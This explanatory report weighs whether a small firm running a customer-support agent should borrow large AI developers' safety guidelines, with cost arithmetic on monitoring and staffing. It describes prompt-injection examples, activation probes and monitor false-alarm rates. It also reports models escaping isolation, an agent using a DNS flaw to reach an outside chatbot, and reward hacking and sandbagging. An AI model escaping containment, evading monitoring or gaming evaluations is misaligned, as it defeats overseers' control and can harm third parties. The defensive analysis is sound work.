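# Adopting a large AI developer's published safety guidelines as a smaller deployer's baseline: costs, gains and risks

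## What a deployer, a published guideline and a baseline are

Companies that train large AI models publish the rules and safeguards they apply to those models, covering how they test a model before release, what they monitor afterwards and who may approve a risky change. A published guideline is any such document, whether a company-wide safety policy, a report on a single model or advice to customers. Smaller deployers are organisations that build products on the same models, often without safety staff of their own. They can adopt a large company's guideline as their baseline, or minimum standard, much as organisations in information security start from a shared list of safeguards and adapt it. Implementing such a list takes staff time and money, and one that a very large company wrote for itself may include safeguards that a firm of forty people cannot run or does not need.

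### Developers, providers and deployers

A developer is a company that trains AI models and offers them to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work, usually without having trained it. Much the same distinction appears in the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED) for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. A provider runs the model and sells access to it. The provider is often the developer, but it can also be a cloud company.

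The EU AI Act uses "provider" more broadly. Its *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. If a shop connects another company's model to its order database and lets it issue refunds, the shop has built an agent, a program in which the model takes actions through other software as well as writing text. The European Commission says that an agent will typically count as an AI system. A shop that builds one and runs it under its own name can therefore be both its provider and its deployer, and borrowing a developer's guideline does not change either legal role.

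The division of labour also limits what any developer's document can cover. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while downstream firms are better placed to understand the setting and the uses. A model provider cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once the model is built into a particular agent with particular tools. For example, a provider that can test whether a model gives dangerous chemistry advice still has no way of knowing whether the shop's refund tool checks the order number.

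### Hosted models and models the deployer runs itself

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and the deployer's software reaches it over the internet through an API (application programming interface). The deployer never holds the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Alternatively, a deployer can download a model whose developer has released the weights and run it on owned or rented machines.

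*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a model service into five layers. With an ordinary public API, the provider operates the first three and the firm that builds the application operates the fourth. A deployer that runs the model in-house operates nearly everything itself.

| Layer | What it contains | Who controls it: hosted model | Who controls it: self-run model |
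|---|---|---|---|
| Model supply | Training data, the model, its safety training | Provider | Developer at first; the deployer can then alter its copy |
| Running the model | Serving software and chips, which many customers share in the hosted case | Provider | Deployer |
| Interface | Logins, rate limits, content policies, billing | Provider | Deployer |
| Context | Instructions, customer messages, retrieved documents, tool results | Deployer | Deployer |
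| Output | Answers that customers see, actions that tools carry out | Mostly the deployer | Deployer |

A deployer using the API sees the model's output, the response time, the bill and sometimes the probability of each word. It cannot inspect the weights or the provider's internal filters. It can change things on its own side, such as the model's instructions, the tools the model can use, the limits on those tools and the checks on an answer before a customer reads it. For everything else it has to trust the provider. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that customers cannot, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against a dishonest provider.

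The deployer needs to maintain that trust after testing a hosted model, because the model can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer version identifiers, five document a fixed snapshot that a customer can keep using, and only two publish a central list showing which dated version a general model name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Providers can also change filters, hidden instructions or the routing of requests without changing the weights. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer is the one in the safety report. The study relied on public documents and standard API access, so a large customer with a negotiated contract may learn more. A small deployer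 usually has only the public documents, so it should record which model version its borrowed rules and its own tests refer to.

Running the model in-house removes this uncertainty but creates other work. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, investigate abuse and update safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that whoever holds the copy can switch off safety tools that sit outside the model, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Both papers are mainly concerned with misuse, but the loss of developer oversight also means that a well-meaning deployer's own staff must do any monitoring or filtering. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,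 advises small organisations to consider hosted services first, since these take over development, hosting and maintenance. It accepts that some firms need enough control over their data or model to justify running one themselves.

### Controls, baselines and tailoring

A control is one specific technical or organisational safeguard, such as a log of every refund or a rule that a second person reviews each change to an agent's instructions. A baseline is the minimum set of controls that an organisation requires for all its AI systems.

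Both terms are standard in information security, where NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a leading reference. NIST, the US standards agency, maintains a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. The 2020 document groups controls from that catalogue into three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and one privacy baseline. To choose a security baseline, an organisation first rates how much harm would follow if information in its system were leaked or corrupted, or if the system became unavailable. It then uses the baseline that matches the highest of the three ratings, so a system gets the stricter set if a leak would be serious, even if an outage would be trivial. All three security baselines include account management. Only the moderate and high ones include separation of duties, which keeps one person from both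 making and approving a sensitive change. US federal agencies must implement a minimum set of these controls, and anyone else may use them voluntarily.

NIST treats the chosen baseline as a starting point. The organisation then tailors it by removing, changing or adding controls to fit its circumstances, and records the reasons. It has to account for every control in the original set, and may not drop one arbitrarily or drop one that the law requires. A responsible official then approves the recorded reasons. A small firm could do the same in a spreadsheet with columns for the control, the decision, the reason and the person who approved it.

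Some controls need little work from the deployer because the model's provider already runs them. These are called inherited controls, and the physical security of the provider's data centres is one example. NIST still expects the owner of each system to judge whether an inherited control protects that system well enough, and it expects whoever runs the control to keep assessment results available. Hosted models fit this scheme imperfectly, because the deployer often cannot match the provider's published results to the exact model it is using. The provider and the deployer each carry out part of a hybrid control. For example, a provider's filter may block instructions for violence, but only the shop can write the rule that its agent must never promise a refund on a competitor's product.

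A compensating control replaces one the organisation cannot operate and serves the same purpose. In NIST's example, a small organisation with very few staff finds it hard to separate duties, so it may instead audit more often, train people for their roles or screen them more strictly when hiring. The substitute should give equivalent or comparable protection, and the organisation has to explain why it could not use the original control and accept the remaining risk.

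NIST's baselines also assume that an organisation has the structure, resources and infrastructure to implement the controls, though NIST acknowledges in a footnote that small businesses may not. CSET similarly criticises AI guidance in general, saying that most of it is presented as broadly applicable but implicitly assumes abundant resources. A smaller deployer that borrows a large developer's account of its own safeguards is likely to meet the same assumption in a stronger form, because the company wrote the account about itself.

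### An example firm

An invented firm makes these choices concrete. It does not exist, and every figure about it is an assumption.

| Feature of the invented firm | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Staff | 40 |
| Engineers working on the customer-support agent | 3 |
| Type of model | Hosted |
| Conversations per month | 200,000 |
| Largest refund the agent can issue | $200 |
| Cost of model use per month | $10,000 |
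| Cost of labour per hour | $100 |

Model use costs the firm five cents a conversation ($10,000 ÷ 200,000). An hour of labour costs as much as model use for 2,000 conversations, so a control that takes an engineer ten hours a month adds $1,000, a tenth of the model bill. Refunds are the most obvious way for the agent to lose money. Fifty wrongful refunds at the $200 limit, or one in every 4,000 conversations, would cost $10,000, as much as a month of model use.

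The firm controls the context layer and most of the output layer, so it can lower the refund limit within hours. It cannot retrain the model or read the provider's monitoring records, and with three engineers it has little room for a separate safety team.

### Why borrow a baseline, and what else the firm could do

The main reason to adopt a developer's guidelines is a lack of expertise. The Canadian toolkit draws on a 2025 workshop and survey with more than 260 participants from 26 countries, and ISED reports that participants often lacked the in-house technical knowledge to put international AI principles into practice. CSET observes that in a small organisation, the person in charge of AI will probably also handle risk management and compliance. A ready-made list saves that person some of the design work and may include hazards the firm had not thought of.

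A smaller deployer could borrow a public standard instead of a developer's guideline, but the one closest to NIST's established method is unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to write overlays for AI, which are sets of controls adapted to a particular technology. (Its name follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) In October 2026 the project page still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. The only overlay text available was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) wrote for organisations that already have the moderate security baseline in place, and a firm of 40 may well not. Other standards are further along, including a Canadian one, recommended by ISED, for organisations with fewer than 500 employees.

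The firm has four realistic options. The first is to rely on the filters and settings that come with the provider's service and add no controls of its own. This costs almost nothing and gives the firm the benefit of work it could never afford to repeat. But it leaves the refund tool unguarded, because the provider has no record of which orders the firm has already refunded.

If the firm wrote its own rules, it could begin with that tool. NIST's *Selecting Security and Privacy Controls* describes this as a legitimate approach, in which an organisation uses its own process rather than starting from a predefined set. It can be more efficient when a system is highly specialised or has a limited purpose, as is arguably true of a support agent with one risky power. But three engineers can only write rules for the dangers they recognise.

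With wholesale adoption, the firm adopts every control in a published set unchanged. It no longer has to argue over each control, and it can tell customers in one sentence which standard it follows. But it also commits itself to any controls that assume a large staff or access to the model's internals. NIST, by contrast, expects organisations to adapt even the baselines it wrote for general use.

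Borrowing and tailoring comes closest to that method. The firm starts from the developer's list, marks which controls it inherits, replaces those it cannot run, drops those that do not apply and adds what the list lacks, such as a check on repeat refunds. NIST likewise says organisations may borrow as many or as few suggestions from its planned AI overlays as apply to them. But tailoring takes time. If the firm spent half an hour on each of 60 controls, another assumed figure, the decisions would cost $3,000 before anyone had implemented anything. Tailoring also lets a busy team remove inconvenient controls, and the written reasons are the main protection against that.

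## Choosing which published guidelines to start from

The simplest way to sort large AI developers' safety documents is by who has to act on them. Some explain how the company decides whether to train or release a new model, and mainly concern its own staff and its regulators. Others advise engineers who build agents, or tell customers what they may do with the service. OpenAI alone published at least four accounts of its safety practices between May and November 2026, and a firm with a customer-support agent could not tell from the titles which of them apply to it.

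### Rules for companies that train frontier models

Leading developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, have adopted frontier safety frameworks, which are protocols for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares these protocols in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include testing each model in ways meant to draw out its full capabilities, typically during training and both before and after deployment. Developers also set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards are insufficient.

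Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, if a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI does not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, describes similar escalation at Anthropic, which takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at Google DeepMind, where internal councils review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

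The example firm makes no decisions of this kind, because it chooses among models that other companies have finished. A shorter framework would not help either. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that begins with preliminary tests that need few resources, but METR wrote it for developers that train models not yet at the frontier.

A famous company's framework may also be weak by the standards of its own field. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The best framework scored 35%, the median was 18% and the worst scored 8%. The scores don't measure how carefully each company behaves, but they are a reason not to choose a framework by its publisher's reputation.

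OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of the mismatch of purpose. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May as a public governance document focused on specific regulatory obligations, while the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of the company's own practice. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of its safety and security framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two OpenAI companies, one for the United States and one for the EU, are responsible for complying with those rules, and customers have no duties under the framework.

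It covers "systemic" risks. OpenAI's definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The example firm's agent can refund at most $200 at a time, so it would have to issue at least five million wrongful refunds to lose $1 billion. At 200,000 conversations a month, that would take 25 months even if every conversation ended in a wrongful $200 refund.

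OpenAI groups systemic risks into four categories: large-scale cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation such as election interference, and loss of control over a model. It sorts models into three tiers by what they can do for every category except manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be theft if a person did it, but the tiers for that risk measure how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive or evade monitoring. A support agent without either ability can still lose money by misreading an order.

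The framework is more useful to the firm as information about a supplier. OpenAI commits to reviewing at least every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs updating, and to publishing material changes to the framework within 30 days. If the firm uses an OpenAI model, it can record both commitments beside its inherited controls and check whether OpenAI keeps them. The framework also outlines how OpenAI handles incidents, from detecting them through support tickets and other channels to finding the root cause and reporting to the authorities. The detailed procedures are in a separate response plan, so a firm that borrowed this outline would have to write its own.

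OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines concern a narrower decision, whether to begin or continue a training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

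According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines require a safety case that covers training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it in real time. A second team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to investigate the cause, tell affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its findings. The company was still putting these rules into practice internally and expected to revise them within weeks.

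Parts of this procedure would make sense elsewhere. A 40-person firm, for example, could ask one engineer to argue against a launch. OpenAI's conclusions do not carry over as readily, because a safety case applies to a given context. A sound argument that a training run is safe does not establish that the finished model should have access to a refund tool.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers more of a model's life cycle, including its release to customers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four overlapping protections. OpenAI trains the model to act as its developers intend, restricts the files, tools and networks the model can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and watches for unusual behaviour so that staff can step in. If one protection fails, the others should prevent the harm,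 reduce it or alert someone in time.

The balance between these protections changes over three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next one:

- In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on the model's own behaviour. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
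- In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and it monitors everything the model does.
- In external deployment, the number and variety of users grow sharply, and some of them want to cause harm. OpenAI adds further tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and searches for abuse across many accounts after release.

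The example firm has no equivalent of the research stage. The later stages are closer to its situation, since it too could let employees try the agent on test orders before customers use it. But much of the content on those stages concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons and attempts to copy the model. The monitoring also requires extra compute, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

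### Guidance on building and running agents

Documents about agents fit the firm better, because anyone who builds an agent has to decide which tools and data it can use. On 3 June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties such as merchants whose sites an agent visits, and users. The Forum recommends that security guidance fit the specific actor and the layers that actor controls, which is a good argument against adopting a document written for somebody else.

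The Forum gives developers the task of making models more resistant to attack. It suggests that deployers draw on established security practices:

- Run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.
- Give it the least access that its task requires.
- Watch for unusual behaviour.
- Check what goes into and comes out of the agent.
- Where appropriate, keep logs that would help staff investigate an incident.

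The main attack these measures address is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the agent reads. In the Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. A customer of the example firm could try something similar by writing in a complaint that the manager has already approved a refund. The Forum also warns of attackers who gradually corrupt an agent's stored memory, and of compromised tools that feed it malicious content.

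Two kinds of defence are available. A deterministic control applies a fixed rule, so refund software that rejects any amount above $200 does so however persuasive the customer is. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier that sorts messages into likely attacks and harmless ones, estimates whether something is wrong and will sometimes make mistakes. The Forum considers both useful, but advises against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is still maturing. It recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning that no message can override. For the firm, the $200 limit therefore belongs in the refund software, because a customer might get the model to ignore a limit that appears only in its written instructions.

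The brief also includes a quick test of how exposed an agent is. An attacker has a much better chance of obtaining private data if the agent can read such data, receives content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. The example firm's agent does all three, since it looks up orders, reads messages from strangers and replies to them. One proposal is to prohibit any agent from having all three abilities, which would end most automated customer support. A less drastic option, also in the brief, is to limit these abilities. The firm could let the agent see only the logged-in customer's orders and reply only within that conversation.

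The Forum calls the brief a preliminary overview and notes that many agent security problems still lack standard tests. It recommends that a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that users may click through such requests without reading them, which gives only the illusion of oversight. The firm would therefore have to decide for itself how large a refund must be before an employee reviews it.

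Individual developers also publish advice on agents. Anthropic's work on trustworthy agents dates from April 2026. OpenAI's November blog post, *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, describes how the company runs agents that keep working over long periods. OpenAI combines five measures: trusted services that manage the agent from outside, a sandbox, automatic review, a separate identity for each agent, and records that let staff see what the agent has done.

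Whether this is a suitable model depends on the agent. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, place OpenClaw in a class of agents that handle files, call tools and install extensions in real operating environments. They consider such agents insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted input, independent action, extensibility and privileged system access. A support agent that can only look up orders and issue small refunds also takes untrusted input and acts independently, but it installs nothing and has no general access to a computer. The OpenAI post would be more relevant if the firm's engineers began using a persistent agent on their own machines.

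### Usage policies that already bind the firm

A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a provider's models. The firm accepts it as part of the contract for a hosted model, so it has to comply while it remains a customer, whatever baseline it chooses. If it breaks the policy, it may lose access to the model its product depends on.

These policies are a poor baseline on their own because they deal mostly with prohibited purposes, such as fraud or building weapons, and an agent with a legitimate purpose can still pay the same refund twice. The firm should copy the clauses that apply to customer support into its baseline and mark them as requirements that tailoring cannot remove. If the firm changes provider, it has to replace these clauses with the new provider's terms.

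### Guidance for ordinary organisations

Governments and standards bodies write for a wider range of organisations. The closest match to the firm's problem is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published on 1 May with agencies from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. It gives practical guidance to organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, mainly those based on large language models. It covers attacks on agents, risks from the agents' own behaviour, and risks from the components and other systems connected to them. It also recommends preparing for future threats.

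The Canadian toolkit from ISED is aimed at organisations of a certain size, and a firm of 40 is well within that range. The agencies' joint guidance covers the type of system the firm runs. The firm can use the toolkit for general questions about adopting AI and the joint guidance for its agent.

Two broader standards apply to almost any organisation that uses AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, is voluntary and organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation works out where it uses AI and whom it could affect. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the ISO standard, but NIST offers no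 such certification for its framework.

Developers also draw on both standards in their own documents. OpenAI lists them as influences on its governance framework, and the Frontier Model Forum considers existing security frameworks, including NIST's main catalogue of controls, still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent. A firm that starts from a public standard therefore loses less of the developers' thinking than it might expect.

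| Document | Who has to act on it | Force for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI's governance framework | OpenAI, which uses it to meet its own legal duties | None |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | OpenAI's training teams and senior reviewers | None |
| OpenAI's account of training to deployment | OpenAI's research, security and product staff | None |
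| Frontier Model Forum's agent brief | Developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users | Voluntary |
| The provider's usage policy | The provider's customers | Binding by contract |
| NCSC-NZ and partners' agent guidance | Organisations that build or run agents | Voluntary in itself |
| ISED toolkit | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Voluntary |
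| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Voluntary, unless a customer's contract requires it |

### How developers' documents compare with public ones

Developers can give more detail than general standards do because they can describe failures in their own systems. A general standard might call for restricting an agent's network access. OpenAI's November account shows how such a restriction can fail. As 日本時事新聞 reported, an agent in training on 20 September exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable model until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. An engineer who reads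 this learns to check DNS settings and to make sure that somebody acts on alerts promptly.

Developers can also react faster. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described changes to its safeguards in August, September and November. The joint government guidance and the Forum's brief both predate the incident. This speed matters less to the example firm than it seems, because OpenAI's models were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, and a support agent has far fewer ways to escape. Frequent updates also mean a borrower has to keep checking whether its copy is current.

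Public bodies are more independent than developers. The agencies behind the joint guidance do not sell models, whereas a developer has reasons to present its own safeguards favourably and to place responsibility on its customers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. That position suits OpenAI, but it is also reasonable, because only the firm can fix its refund software and the same principle leaves the developer responsible for the model. Omissions from a developer's document are a more serious worry. The firm should not expect a provider to point out that a smaller model, or no model at all, would make the product safer.

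Recognition depends on the audience. A developer's framework can help that developer satisfy a regulator without being a standard that customers recognise. A purchasing department is more likely to accept an ISO certificate than a supplier's promise to follow OpenAI's practices, because certification involves an outside audit. Guidance signed by agencies from five countries should also carry weight with a cautious buyer, although it comes with no certificate. A developer's name may still reassure customers who know little about standards.

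### Six questions for choosing

A small firm can screen candidate guidelines with six questions, using the first two to rule documents out and the other four to help rank the rest.

1. Does the document ask anything of a deployer? The two OpenAI frameworks and the safety-case guidelines fail here, since they govern a developer's decisions about its own models. The November account passes in part, because it covers release to customers.

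2. Does it address harms that the firm could cause? For the example firm these are wrongful refunds, leaked order details and false promises to customers. The Forum's brief deals directly with agents that leak data or take actions outside their intended scope. The remaining parts of OpenAI's November account mostly concern much larger harms, so the firm can set it aside as a starting point and still consult it for individual controls.

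3. Can an employee check whether the firm meets each item? "Give the agent the least access it needs" is too vague to check. "The agent can read only the orders of the logged-in customer" can be tested in a few minutes. Almost every general document needs some rewriting of this kind, and the firm should prefer one that needs less.

4. Does it have a date, and does somebody maintain it? The firm should record which version it borrowed and look for a newer one at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months.

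5. Who wrote it, and what do they sell? A developer's commercial interest is no reason to reject good technical advice. It is a reason to compare the advice with a source that has no model to sell.

6. Will anyone outside the firm recognise it? If a large customer makes ISO/IEC 42001 certification a condition of a contract, that requirement may outweigh every other answer. With no such customer, a firm of 40 can use the standard as a reference and put off certification.

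Given these answers, the example firm would start from the Forum's list for deployers, which is short and covers the parts of the system that the firm controls. It would then check the joint government guidance for anything the list omits, and add the relevant clauses of its provider's usage policy as fixed requirements. A company that retrains an open model for its own use makes some of the decisions that developers make, so METR's template for models below the frontier might be a reasonable place for it to start instead.

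## Controls that depend on scale or infrastructure

Even a well-chosen guideline can contain controls that a 40-person firm cannot run. These scale-dependent controls work or pay for themselves only with a large staff, spare computing power, a lot of data or access to the model's internals. The monitoring that OpenAI adopted for its own models in August 2026 depends on all four, and on the authority to stop the model.

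### OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring requirements

OpenAI published the requirements on 18 August, after its models had broken into another company's systems and early tests had suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might be exceptionally good at hacking. The monitoring starts with small classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

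OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rules apply to reinforcement learning and to tests in which a model uses tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, they apply to all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, which is the compute used to run models rather than train them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal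 research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before any human response.

The August rules protect OpenAI's own research and internal use, so they don't check the example firm's refunds. If the firm copied them to control its support agent, it would face five obstacles.

### Access to model internals

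As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that detects patterns in these activations. To make one, a developer runs the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations and fits a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score *w·x + b*, where *x* is the list of activations at one token, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. The system flags the text if the score passes a chosen threshold.

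Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The probe's low computing needs make it practical for a developer to check every token.

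A firm that uses a hosted model doesn't receive the model's activations, so it cannot run a probe. It can check the model's inputs and outputs. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that text-based safeguards work with any model, including one behind an API, but can only use the text as evidence. A probe can sometimes detect a problem before the model has written anything harmful. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report on frontier mitigations, probes may also detect a problem when both the request and the answer look harmless.

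How much the firm loses by not seeing the model's internal state depends on the harm it needs to detect. Those hidden signals matter a great deal to a developer worried about a model deceiving its overseers, but the firm can find a wrongful refund in its order system without them.

Access alone would not solve the problem either. The Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model version, so a customer would have to replace a working probe whenever the provider changed the model. Providers do not always announce such changes.

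### Spare compute

Without activations, the firm would need a second model to read the conversations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, warn that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model can double the cost. For the example firm, that would raise monthly model use from $10,000 to $20,000. A monitor at a fifth of the price would add $2,000, the same 20% that OpenAI reports. But OpenAI's first stage is so cheap that most of the budget can go to investigating a few cases closely, while the firm would spend its whole budget on having a weaker model read everything once, quickly. The Forum warns that smaller monitors may be less accurate.

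Compute is mainly a question of price for short customer conversations, but it becomes a harder limit when somebody has to investigate a large volume of agent activity. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR used AI to examine about 1,300 transcripts after the OpenAI incident, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use, as much as the example firm spends in 40 months. OpenAI also had to raise METR's usage limit, at METR's request, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An ordinary customer might not get such an increase even if it offered to pay more.

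The firm's logs are much shorter, so it should never need a review of that size. But a guideline that calls for a full automated investigation after every serious alert may have been written for firms with that capacity. A developer can also move computing power between purposes. OpenAI accepted great cost and delays to its frontier research while it tightened security in its research environments. The example firm has no research to delay, and any extra spending comes out of its product budget.

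### Staff at all hours

OpenAI's 30-minute limit also applies at night and at weekends. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each before leave, which is over a tenth of the example firm. If we also assume each person is away for six weeks a year, the position takes about 4.7 people. OpenAI pages three teams, and covering one position in each around the clock would take 12.6 people before leave, nearly a third of the firm.

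Paging someone on call costs less than staffing a desk around the clock because the person can sleep until something happens. The firm's three engineers could each be on call one week in three, which might be tolerable if they were paged once a month. A large developer can share the same duty among many more people, and a company with offices in distant time zones can cover the night with staff who are already at work.

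The rule also depends on the organisation being able to tolerate a pause. When OpenAI stops a training run, it loses research time. The example firm's agent handles about 270 conversations an hour on average. If an alert arrived at midnight and nobody looked at it until eight, a pause would leave up to 2,200 conversations unanswered, though probably fewer because most customers would be asleep.

The firm would also need people to review the alerts. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of its conversations is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Of 200,000 conversations a month, 20 would be harmful, and the monitor would flag 18 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. At five minutes an alert, review would take about 85 hours a month, or about half of a full-time job.

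More than 98% of these alerts are false, even though the monitor correctly passes 99.5% of harmless conversations, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. A monitor that caught all 20 harmful cases would barely reduce the work. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.05%, the firm would get about 100 false alerts and review would take about ten hours.

An alert would arrive every 43 minutes on average, day and night, so the on-call arrangement would fail unless something sorted the alerts before they reached an engineer.

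Real false alarm rates can be much higher than 0.5%. Hall and Thompson tested several current models on logs of AI agents at work, in which METR had already labelled the misbehaviour. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Catching more cases meant more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not look feasible where it is essential to catch nearly every case. Customer conversations are simpler than those logs, so the firm might do better. At a 5% false alarm rate, it would have 10,000 false alerts a month and more than 800 hours of review.

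The table compares the firm with a developer that has a thousand times the traffic and the same monitor.

| Per month | Example firm | Developer with 1,000 times the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 | 200 million |
| Harmful conversations | 20 | 20,000 |
| True alerts | 18 | 18,000 |
| False alerts | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Review at five minutes an alert | 85 hours | 85,000 hours |
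| Full-time reviewers | Half of one | About 490 |

The share of false alerts is the same at both sizes, but the developer has far more of them and so has a much better reason to automate. An automated second review might keep 95% of the true alerts, dismiss 98% of the false ones, and take 1,000 hours to build and test. It would cut the developer's human review from 85,000 hours a month to about 3,100, saving more than 1,000 hours within a day. The firm's review would fall from 85 hours a month to three, so the firm would need about a year to save 1,000 hours. By then its products, its agent and the monitoring model may all have changed.

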